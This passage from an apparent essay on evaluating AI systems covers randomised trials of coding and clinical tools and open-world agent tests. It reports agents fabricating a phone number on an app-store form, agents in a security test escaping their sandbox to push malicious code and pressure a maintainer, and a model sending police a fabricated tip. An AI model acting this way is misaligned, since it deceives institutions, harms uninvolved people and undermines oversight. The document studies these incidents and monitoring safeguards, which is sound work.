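This result is a strong reason not to replace a trial with a survey of users. The developers were experts doing familiar work, and they had recorded their time on every task. They still got the direction of the effect wrong, probably because nobody can know how long a task would have taken under the other condition. The measured times were also self-reported, but reporting the hours spent on one task is easier than estimating a tool's effect over months.

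The trial provides much weaker evidence about AI and programming in general. The developers worked on projects they already knew very well, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. Earlier experiments with artificial tasks had found speedups of 21% and 56%. In one of them, programmers wrote a very basic web server, a task that resembles many examples in a language model's training data. Other studies found that AI raised output by 14% to 51% in real workplaces, but they measured output by things like lines of code, which can increase just because the code is wordier.

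#### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced completion time by 18% for the ten developers from the first trial, with a range from 38% less to 9% more, and by 4% for the 47 new developers, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real speedup was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for \$50 an hour, so those most enthusiastic about AI did not take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how much time they had spent on each task.

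Random assignment can't correct for tasks that developers leave out of the trial. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 60% on the other half. If the developer submits only tasks from the first half, even a perfectly run trial will show a saving of 10%. Selective submission may have affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, as well as large, open-ended ones.

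Shorter experiments with better pay might reduce this problem, as METR suggests. Giving everyone a fixed set of tasks might also help, but it would bring back some of the artificiality that the original trial was designed to avoid. The city's text reminders are easier to test, because few residents will refuse to be in the control group if they have never heard of the reminders.

### Better medical notes, but no clear gain for patients

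The trials of AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, measured both the work product and the effect. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses the tool to check the notes clinicians type during a visit. A green mark means the tool has found no problem, a yellow mark comes with advice, and clinicians must acknowledge a red mark before they can continue.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly given the tool to half of the clinicians. Doctors rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients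 whose clinicians did not have the tool, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

All the clinicians who answered a survey said the tool had improved their care, and 75% called the improvement "substantial". Language models that graded the same visits were also more favorable to the tool than the doctors who graded them. By GPT-4.1's grading, the tool reduced treatment errors by 22%, compared with 13% by the doctors' grading. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, so an independent trial would be useful, though the modest results don't look like an attempt to flatter the product.

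A later trial with independent funding, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics. It randomised clinicians instead of patients, because clinicians who had learned something from the tool would still know it when treating patients without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Research assistants called the patients after three and 14 days, without knowing which of them had been treated with the tool's help.

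Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 patients whose clinicians did not (2.0%). But the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 585 patients saw a clinician without the tool and 90 saw one with it, while at another the numbers were 401 and 1,088. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is this adjusted estimate, not a fall in the actual count.

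The notes were clearly better. A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits. The odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. Some of this improvement may be in the notes rather than the care, since clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into them. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups.

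#### Was the trial too small?

Treatment failure turned out to be too rare for a trial of this size to detect a modest benefit. The researchers had planned to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which requires about 2,400 patients per group by the formula used for the court reminders. They increased this number by half because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each adds less information than an unrelated patient would. They also allowed for losing 10% of patients, and set a target of 9,000.

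Halving treatment failures would be an unusually large effect for a tool that checks notes. The adjusted estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible and might still be worthwhile because the tool costs 4 cents per patient. A co-author told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

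Better notes may still lead to better health over a longer period or in a larger group of patients. But a developer who had measured only the notes would have reported a clear success, even though the result for treatment failures was inconclusive. Measuring both showed that the tool improved the clinicians' work without a detectable benefit to their patients.

### Why results vary with the user, task and setting

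A trial measures the average effect on the people and tasks in it, and a different mix can give a very different average. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, randomly assigned 68 German medical students to diagnose three written cases with or without GPT-4o. Both groups could use websites and books. Students with GPT-4o named the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without it.

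So few students were enough because the outcome was easy to measure and the researchers were looking for a fairly large effect. For an effect of $d$ standard deviations, the same reasoning as for the reminders gives $n \approx 16/d^2$ people per group. The researchers assumed $d = 0.7$, which requires 33, and recruited 34.

The model's effect varied widely between the three cases. For a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with the model were right, and none of those without it were. For a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, 52.9% of students with the model were right, compared with 55.9% of those without it. In this case, 73.5% of the students with the model had the right answer before they consulted it, but GPT-4o usually suggested juvenile arthritis and many of them believed it. If all three cases had been like this one, the trial would have found no benefit from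 the model.

Experience also matters, because these students had barely studied the specialty they were working in, and a model can add more to their knowledge than to a specialist's. Becker and colleagues chose experts for their own trial partly because earlier research had generally found larger gains from AI for less experienced workers.

The rules of the experiment also affected the result. Supervisors had the students enter the whole case and repeat the step if they left anything out. This prevented the loss of information that greatly worsened the results in Bean and colleagues' medical-advice trial, where people described their symptoms in their own words. The students with the model answered each case both before and after consulting it, so a little of their gain might have come from taking a second look. They took 505 seconds on average, compared with 287 for the others, and a busy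 clinic might not have that time.

At Penda, the effect of AI Consult depended on how managers introduced it. In the first month, clinicians who had the tool left almost as many serious problems uncorrected as those who didn't, although a review found that the red alerts were generally good. Penda then appointed a colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians who ignored it, and showed each of them how they compared with their peers. Clinicians then responded to more of the alerts. Penda also persuaded some clinicians to type their notes during the visit, because advice about a prescription comes too late once the patient has gone to collect the medicine. A hospital that bought the same software without taking these measures probably would not see the same reduction in errors.

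If a trial reports separate effects for different groups, a city can adjust them to its own population. In New York, the texts reduced missed court dates by 12.5 points among people from the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods and 6.4 points among everyone else. A city where half of the recipients lived in similarly poor neighbourhoods might expect

$$0.5 \times 12.5 + 0.5 \times 6.4 \approx 9.5$$

points. This is a reasonable starting point but not a substitute for a local trial. It assumes that poverty is the only relevant difference between the two cities, and Fishbane and colleagues describe the analysis by neighbourhood as exploratory.

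### The same programme run by a charity and a government

Governments often adopt programmes that a charity or a research team has tested on a small scale. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) tested whether a programme's effect depends on which organisation runs it. Earlier trials had found that pupils learn more when schools hire extra teachers on short-term contracts, under which teachers can lose their jobs if they perform badly. Kenya's government planned to hire 18,000 such teachers.

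The researchers randomly assigned 192 state primary schools from all eight provinces to three groups of 64. One group got no extra teacher. Each school in the other two groups got a contract teacher, managed by the charity World Vision in one group and by the government in the other. The contracts were the same in both groups.

World Vision's teachers raised test scores by about 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile. The government's teachers had no detectable effect, and observable differences between the two groups of teachers explained little of the gap.

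The more likely explanations involve the institutions. The national teachers' union fought the plan to hire 18,000 contract teachers and demanded permanent jobs for them. This may have led the government's teachers to doubt that their jobs depended on their performance, although the union's agreements did not formally cover teachers in the experiment. The government's teachers also waited longer for their salaries, and their schools got fewer monitoring visits. Pupils improved less where salaries were late, but the researchers found no significant link between pupils' improvement and the number of visits. They present these explanations as tentative because they didn't randomise any of these conditions.

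Despite the experiment's result, governments may still be able to run programmes that charities have tested. Bold and colleagues mention large deworming campaigns as a success. Giving a child a pill probably depends less on the employer's credibility than motivating a teacher does.

If the agent's developer ran a successful trial, the city might not get the same result once the clerk's office took over. The developer's engineers might correct a wrong phone number within an hour, while the clerk's office might take a week. If defence lawyers opposed the system, they might advise their clients to ignore its messages, which they would have had no reason to do during a small pilot. A trial shows how well a programme works when a particular organisation delivers it, so the most useful trial for the city would have its own clerks run the agent.

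### When one person's gain is another's loss

The usual analysis of a trial assumes that treating one person doesn't affect anyone else. Suppose 200 people are competing for 100 jobs, and an AI system helps half of them apply. If 60 people with help and 40 without it get jobs, the trial will show a gain of 20 percentage points. But there are still only 100 jobs, so the system has only changed who gets them.

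Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, designed a trial in France to measure this. It tested intensive counselling for young graduates who had been looking for work for at least six months. They randomised in two steps:

1. In each of 235 local labor markets, chance set the share of eligible job seekers who would get an offer of counselling: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.
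2. Within each area, chance selected the people who would get the offer.

The areas with no counselling show how job seekers fare when none of their competitors have been counselled. An ordinary trial lacks this comparison because its control group lives in the same area as the people who get counselling.

After eight months, people who had been offered counselling were 2.5 points more likely to have a stable job than others in the same area. But those others were 2.1 points less likely to have one than people in areas without any counselling. The benefit compared with areas where the programme didn't exist was therefore only

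$$2.5 - 2.1 = 0.4$$

points, which is indistinguishable from zero. According to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, even the advantage over others in the same area had disappeared after a year. Only 35% of those offered counselling had enrolled, so many people in this group faced the extra competition without getting any help themselves.

The evidence of displacement is suggestive but not conclusive. The 2.1-point loss was significant only at the 10% level, and it did not clearly grow with the share of people counselled, as one would expect if displacement caused it. In areas where jobs were especially scarce, the loss was 7.7 points. Crépon and colleagues conclude that the programme created a negligible number of jobs for its cost.

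Displacement is probably a minor problem for plain court reminders, because one person's attendance seldom prevents someone else's. It could matter more if the agent also helped residents reschedule their hearings. If there are only twenty late-afternoon slots a week, residents who use the agent may take all of them, and a parent who doesn't use it may then miss a morning hearing. A trial comparing the two groups would make the agent look effective even if total attendance had not changed.

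An intervention can also help people in the control group, and the trial then understates its benefit. A resident who gets a reminder may tell a friend who has a hearing on the same day, or a clinician with AI Consult may pass on what they learned from it. Agweyu and colleagues could not fully rule out such effects at Penda, where clinicians from both groups worked in the same buildings.

To measure such effects, the city would have to randomise whole courthouses instead of residents. This takes far more people, and a city with three courthouses has too few to randomise.

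### Decisions, harms and systems that trials can't cover

A chief judge's decision to stop issuing warrants for minor offences happens only once, so there is no group to compare it with. A trial can still help with parts of the decision, for example by testing a gentler policy on randomly chosen cases before the judge adopts it for every case.

Trials can also miss rare effects because they include too few people. The independent reviewers of the Penda trial attributed no serious harm to AI Consult among the 4,693 patients in its main analysis. But when $n$ people have no such events, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$, or one patient in about 1,600 in this trial. At that rate, more than 600 people would be seriously harmed over a million visits. Agweyu and colleagues therefore warn against treating the lack of a difference between the groups as proof that the tool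 is as safe as ordinary care.

Rare benefits are just as hard to detect. A clinician at Penda told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whom she would have diagnosed with a cold and sent home. The tool prompted her to check his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. Finding the defect may have mattered more than dozens of improved notes, but such cases are too rare to change an average much, and a defect that goes unnoticed for years would not count as a treatment failure within 14 days.

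Slow effects require a longer trial, and by the time it ends, the AI system may be obsolete. The Penda trial enrolled its patients between April and July 2025 and appeared in a journal in June 2026. It tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, which was well behind the best models by then. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark" instead of a fixed estimate of what such systems can do. AI Consult was built so that Penda could easily switch to another model, so even a clinic using a tool of the same name may be using something the trial didn't test. The participant in METR's first trial expected its result to go out of date even faster, and thought citing it three months later would be a mistake.

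Institutions don't always wait for a trial's results. Kenya's government hired 18,000 contract teachers in October 2010, a year before the trial of that policy ended. The largest gains in the trial came where teachers were paid more and parents were trained to oversee them, but the national programme did not adopt these features.

The city could address some of these problems by running its trial indefinitely. Each time the developer released a new version of the agent, the city would randomly assign residents to the old or new version, and everyone would get a reminder. The city would detect a version that did serious damage, but small improvements would be much harder to confirm. If a new version lowered missed court dates from 29% to 28%, a court with 1,000 hearings a month would need more than five years to detect the difference reliably.

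## Open-world evaluations and their harm to outsiders

A trial needs a finished agent, a fixed procedure and thousands of hearings. Well before that, the city may want to know whether an agent can do the whole job, including parts that nobody thought to put in a sandbox, such as getting a password from the court's IT office or answering a resident who replies in Portuguese. The simplest way to find out is to let the agent do the real job once and read the record of everything it did.

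Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, call this an open-world evaluation. They use five dimensions to tell it apart from an ordinary benchmark:

| Dimension | Typical sandboxed benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Isolated environment | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work, in many connected steps |
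| Number of tasks | A large set | One or a few |
| Human intervention | Only to set up the test | Allowed when an obstacle has nothing to do with the ability under test |
| Method of evaluation | One score over many runs | Close reading of the agent's logs |

An evaluation can count as open-world without matching the right-hand column in every row. In one experiment at Anthropic, agents spent two weeks and about \$20,000 writing a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. The agents worked in a sandbox, but Kapoor and colleagues count the experiment because it was a single long task that people followed closely.

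Open-world evaluations are mainly meant to show what agents can do under favorable conditions, before those abilities become cheap and common. Benchmarks are poorly suited to this. They can overstate ability, because any task defined precisely enough to score can also be trained on. They can also understate it, because an agent that could otherwise do the job may fail at a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block programs. In an open-world evaluation, a person can solve the puzzle and let the agent continue.

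A single success shows that something is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often it will happen. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 20% of the time. The probability of at least one success in ten attempts, known as pass@10, is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%.$$

The probability that all ten attempts succeed, called pass^10 in the simulated customer-service tests, is about one in ten million. A developer who publishes only the best run could make this agent look ready for work. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want evaluators who can afford it to report success rates over many attempts or per dollar spent.

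With so few runs, luck can also outweigh the difference between two agents, so these evaluations can't rank them. No one can repeat the evaluations exactly, because the internet changes and next year's agent may find an account of this year's test online. Human help makes it harder to tell how much of the work the agent did. The logs may run to hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so even careful readers will miss things.

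Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations:

1. State which ability the test measures and what a success would show.
2. Let people remove incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how they step in.
3. Analyse the agent's logs and publish them.
4. Monitor the run as it happens, for example with a second agent that flags anything odd.
5. Rehearse first, to find faults in the setup.
6. Report the cost.

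The C compiler shows why the first matters. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those from a standard compiler with its optimisations turned off. Enthusiasts were impressed that months of expert work had been done in days, while critics thought the compiler was poor. Both were right, because nobody had decided beforehand whether the experiment was meant to test how fast the work could be done or how good the compiler would be.

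The list has no rule about asking the people an agent contacts. A sandbox has no such people, but in a live setting they may be the reason for running the test.

### An app in Apple's store

Kapoor and colleagues began a series of open-world evaluations, called CRUX, by asking an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They already knew that models could write simple apps, but wanted to know whether an agent could handle Apple's review and the paperwork, which includes security certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy at a public address and compliance forms.

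The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 through OpenClaw, software that lets a model operate a computer over long periods. It had its own virtual Mac, an email account and an Apple developer account. The researchers told it this was an evaluation and they would count avoidable requests for help. They spent about eight hours and \$50 on the setup. They also ran two rehearsals, stopping before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers.

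In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple took 10 days to decide. The run cost about \$1,000 in total. Development and submission cost \$25, and the rest went on checking every few minutes whether Apple had replied. These checks cost \$35 an hour at first, a rate that would have added up to \$8,400 over 10 days. Without prompting, the agent handed the checks to helper agents and kept shorter notes, which cut the cost to \$3 an hour.

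People stepped in five times, four of them for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. Apple doesn't let software approve certain security dialogs, the researchers required a person to approve the release, and OpenClaw crashed once. The fifth was the agent's own failure, because it lost track of login details the researchers had given it. When they reminded it, it found another key among its files and carried on.

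The count of interventions omits the agent's most worrying action. The agent asked for help with the login details, but when Apple's form required a phone number, it made one up, using a number reserved for fiction. The researchers discovered this only later, in the logs. They suspect that counting requests for help may have encouraged it. A score that penalizes questions favors an agent that guesses, as does a benchmark that gives no credit for answering "unknown".

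Apple approved the app. Its sound switch does nothing, and its screenshot in the store has obvious formatting errors.

### What an institution's approval verifies

Apple's approval was a real decision by an institution. It shows that an agent can get a simple app through Apple's review with very little help. It doesn't show that the app works properly, that the information on the form was true, or that the app makes its users calmer.

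The city would face the same limit if its agent asked the court to reschedule a hearing and a clerk agreed. A program could confirm from the calendar that the hearing had moved. But the agent might have invented the resident's reason for rescheduling, just as it invented the phone number, and the clerk's approval would not reveal this.

One approval is also poor evidence of how later submissions would fare. Apple's reviewers raised no serious objections, so the test did not show how the agent would respond to a rejection. And if agents start submitting many apps, Apple may well change how it reviews them. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple's security team about their results four weeks before publication so that it could prepare.

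Approval is an even weaker signal when the institution's decisions are inconsistent. Some developers have tested AI systems by having them write research papers and submitting these to conferences. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that conference decisions depend heavily on luck. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

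A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of at least one success. Readers would need to know about the other papers to judge that success.

Kirgis and colleagues therefore used a different judge in a later CRUX case. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent gets the main question of a good research paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work. These authors have spent months on the question, and the agent can't look up their answer. The group did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. For each, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, \$3,000 for model use, computing power for experiments and access to the open web.

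The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed sensible ideas but dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times and never got an acceptance. They mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing course, and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

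These reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, also acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about whether AI will soon improve itself. A second agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions, so the choice of model and software probably wasn't the main cause. In this kind of test, a failure is still weaker evidence than a success, because a newer model or better setup may succeed a few months later. The group planned to repeat the test with newer models and more papers.

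### Simulated shops and real ones

Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, first used Vending-Bench, a simulation of a vending machine, to test how well language models run a business. It then worked with Anthropic on a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop's first month or so in 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers over the company's messaging system.

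The model, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. Customers talked it into discounts and free items. Someone asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, which started a craze for metal cubes that Claudius sold at a loss. When an employee pointed out that 99% of its customers worked at Anthropic and got a 25% staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, then brought them back within days. It also passed up easy profits, such as an offer of \$100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost \$15 online.

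Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the business did much better in its second phase. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London, with a customer database, a record of what each item had cost and a proper web browser. By December 2025, the business rarely lost money in any week.

Anthropic credits much of the improvement to making Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request. An AI manager called Seymour Cash helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after Anthropic added it, but it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Seymour Cash and Claudius used the same underlying model, so they shared many blind spots.

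It is impossible to say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept altering the models, tools and instructions. The staff who were Claudius's customers also grew tired of pestering it for deals, which would have raised profits even with the old model. When reporters at The Wall Street Journal tried both versions of the shop in their newsroom, at Anthropic's invitation, they found new ways to get things for free.

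The failures are more useful than the profits because many came from things a simulation's designer would probably have left out.

| What happened | Where it came from | What a simulation would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius sold metal cubes at a loss | A joke among customers | A sudden fashion for tungsten |
| It told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist | The model itself | A check on payment details |
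| It announced that an employee had been elected chief executive | A staff member's false claim about a vote | Staff who lie for fun |
| It offered an employee \$10 an hour to guard the fridge | A report of shoplifting | Limits on who may hire, and California's minimum wage |
| It and its manager were ready to fix a price for onions months ahead | A customer's proposal | A 1958 US law against onion futures |

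Each of these would be easy to add to a simulation now, but hardly anyone would have thought of the onion law before an engineer proposed the contract. A live test can therefore improve later simulations even if it is run only once and produces no reliable score.

Project Vend was less open than it looked. In the first phase, Claudius's email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler. In the second phase, Claudius could not pay for anything, so a person had to approve every purchase. Most customers worked for the company running the experiment. These conditions limited the harm from Claudius's mistakes, and the people affected mostly found them funny.

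Andon Labs has since given an AI system a three-year retail lease in San Francisco and asked it to make a profit. Kapoor and colleagues cite this shop, Andon Market, as part of a move from simulated shops to real ones. The shop has a landlord, needs permits and serves passers-by, so running it can reveal problems that running an office fridge can't. But the AI's mistakes also affect people who have no part in the experiment.

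### People who never agreed to take part

AI Village, a project of the group AI Digest, gives several agents a shared goal and lets them pursue it for weeks on the internet. The agents have built word games and started a newsletter. According to Kapoor and colleagues, they also attempted to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. One such email is a trivial nuisance, but if 300 arrived and each took two minutes to read and delete, strangers would have spent ten hours on the experiment without being asked.

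A far more serious case occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI had given them internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent went beyond the simulated network and acted against real people or organisations.

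In the worst incident, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases human vigilance only narrowly prevented it. The behavior began on 25 July. Nobody was monitoring the test itself for such actions, and AISI noticed them on 28 July because its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic.

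The 10 runs were 9 of Mythos 5's 43 attempts (21%) and 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). These rates are a poor guide to what either model would do elsewhere. One agent left public messages that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a faulty instruction also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task as intended. AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had everything they needed.

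In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations to examine whether the model had simply mistaken real people for part of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar but less striking results. A tester therefore can't protect outsiders by relying on the agent to work out who is real.

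*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes problems in Anthropic's own tests. Models exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. Anthropic considers the effects minimal and the behavior much less serious than the security incidents it had reported earlier.

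Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page described an unsolved killing and had a Philadelphia police form for tips, which the model used to report a sighting it had made up. A list of forbidden actions can only cover those its writer has thought of. The model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

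The police said that the tip, dated 18 July, had been marked as spam and that no investigator received it. They still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". That description and Anthropic's, "minimal", are both reasonable, because Anthropic was judging what had happened, while the police also had to consider what could have happened if an officer had spent those two months looking for the person in the tip. Testers are poorly placed to assess such harm alone because they may not know how an institution uses what it receives.

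### What a test loses when it goes offline

Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches behavior like this. AISI is instead building finer controls on what agents can reach and monitoring tests as they run. It is also requiring testers to justify internet access, which had been standard in its cyber tests.

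Running these tests offline protects outsiders from the agents, but it also prevents testers from seeing how outsiders and institutions respond to them. A copy of the police website could have shown that Claude would send a false tip, but not that the police would treat the tip as spam or that Anthropic would take two months to notice. Customers still run agents on the live internet, so a problem that testers no longer see may first appear in ordinary use, where fewer people may be reading the logs.

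Even so, Anthropic's pause seems right while its monitoring is unreliable. The case for a live test is that people learn from what goes wrong, and they can't learn from a false police tip they don't know about. Once the monitoring works, the argument for keeping every test offline is much weaker, especially for tasks that exist only because other people are involved.

Internet access and contact with people are also separate choices. Claudius couldn't email a stranger, yet it dealt with real customers every day. AISI's agents had a task that involved no outside people, but they could reach outsiders through an open internet connection.

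### How to test without unwilling participants

The most obvious safeguard is to ask people to take part. The authors who graded the agents' research papers had agreed to do so, and most of Claudius's customers worked for Anthropic, which ran it. But people behave differently when they know about a test. Anthropic's staff began trying to trick Claudius almost immediately, so they were very good at finding weaknesses but did not behave like ordinary shoppers.

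For court reminders, the city could recruit volunteers with real upcoming hearings and have a clerk send them the usual notice too, so that a wrong date from the agent would be less likely to lead to an arrest. The city would learn what confuses people and what they write back, but little about whether the agent raises attendance, because the volunteers would be unusually willing and would have a second reminder.

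Testers can also tell an institution about a test in advance. The court could name someone to call when the agent makes a mistake and agree on who may stop the test. But officials who know which requests come from an agent may check them more carefully than usual. A chief judge could avoid this by approving the test without telling individual clerks which requests to expect. The clerks would then take part without consenting, which is easier to defend for an ordinary scheduling request than for an attempt to deceive them. An institution also can't consent on behalf of everybody it deals with. GitHub, which hosted the software project in AISI's test, could have agreed to an experiment on its site, but its consent would not have covered the project's maintainers.

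Replica services, such as a copied website or a fake court calendar, involve no outsiders. They are most useful for showing whether an agent will try to do something harmful. If an agent submits an invented tip through a copy of a police form, the tester doesn't need to know how the police would respond. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 behaved in their replicas much as it had in the original incident, and they recommend taking such behavior seriously even when a model reasons that the situation is simulated. Good behavior in a replica is weaker evidence, because the model may have recognized the test. A replica also can't show whether the agent's reminders raise attendance.

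The last safeguard is to have a person approve every action that reaches the outside world. This is how Anthropic controlled Claudius's purchases, and the researchers in the App Store case required it before the app's release. Suppose that the city's agent sends three reminders for each of 1,000 hearings a month. If a clerk takes 30 seconds to check each one, approval takes

$$3{,}000 \times 30 \text{ seconds} = 25 \text{ hours}$$

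a month, which is affordable for a test and perhaps even afterwards. Conversations would take longer, because a resident who asks a question at 11 p.m. would have to wait until a clerk was at work.

Approval works only if the clerk can spot errors. An invented phone number looks like a real one, so the clerk needs the court calendar and contact list open beside the message. The clerk may also stop reading closely after thousands of correct reminders. The city could measure this by occasionally inserting a message with a wrong date, which the system would hold back even if the clerk approved it.

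## Records, audits and liability when the effect cannot be checked

A clerk who reads every court reminder before it goes out can catch a wrong date, but can't know whether the message will bring anyone to court. Police forces, schools and hospitals have long employed people whose work poses the same problem. These institutions rely heavily on process checks, which examine whether someone had the authority to act, took the required steps and kept a record, rather than what effect the work had.

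### What a manager can see

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies by whether managers can observe their outputs (what staff do day to day) and their outcomes (what changes as a result).

| Type of agency | Outputs visible? | Outcomes visible? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | An office that pays pensions |
| Procedural | Yes | No | An army in peacetime |
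| Craft | No | Yes | An army at war |
| Coping | No | No | Police officers on patrol |

In peacetime, generals can watch their soldiers train, but without a battle they can't tell whether the training works. In a war, they can't watch every unit, but they soon find out who has won. A patrol officer works mostly out of supervisors' sight, and nobody knows how many crimes the patrol prevented.

Managers tend to control what they can see. In a procedural agency they insist on standard procedures, and in a coping agency they often have little information except complaints.

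A clerk who phones residents about their hearings has a coping job, because nobody hears most of the calls or knows which ones made a difference. If an AI agent takes over and the city logs its messages, the job becomes procedural, because the city can see far more of the work than it could with the clerk but still doesn't know which messages made a difference.

Wilson (1993), in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, suggested that agencies whose goals are too vague to test directly look at how private schools, colleges and hospitals handle the same problem. Medicine has a particularly well-developed answer, which courts apply when a patient sues.

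### The standard of care

A bad result is not enough to prove that a doctor was negligent, because patients can get worse under excellent treatment. Courts therefore compare the doctor's conduct with a standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done with the information available at the time.

In the English case *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered fractures after a hospital gave him electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether to use relaxants. The hospital won because a responsible body of medical opinion supported what it had done.

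The patient must also show that the mistake caused the harm. In another English case, from the 1960s, a hospital sent a sick night watchman home without examining him, and he died of arsenic poisoning. The hospital had been negligent, but his widow lost because he would almost certainly have died anyway. The court could conclude this because doctors know how arsenic kills and how long treatment takes, but nobody knows as much about why a particular resident missed a hearing.

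The city could judge its agent by a similar standard, asking whether a competent clerk would have sent the same message. This would work well for a wrong date or a threatening tone, but less well for things no clerk has done, such as holding 500 conversations at once, because there is no settled practice to compare them with.

### Rules about planning and records

Regulators face this problem with whole industries. They can require a factory to install a particular filter, or they can limit its pollution and let the owner decide how to comply. *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) traces regulating results back to the Code of Hammurabi, under which a builder could be put to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner.

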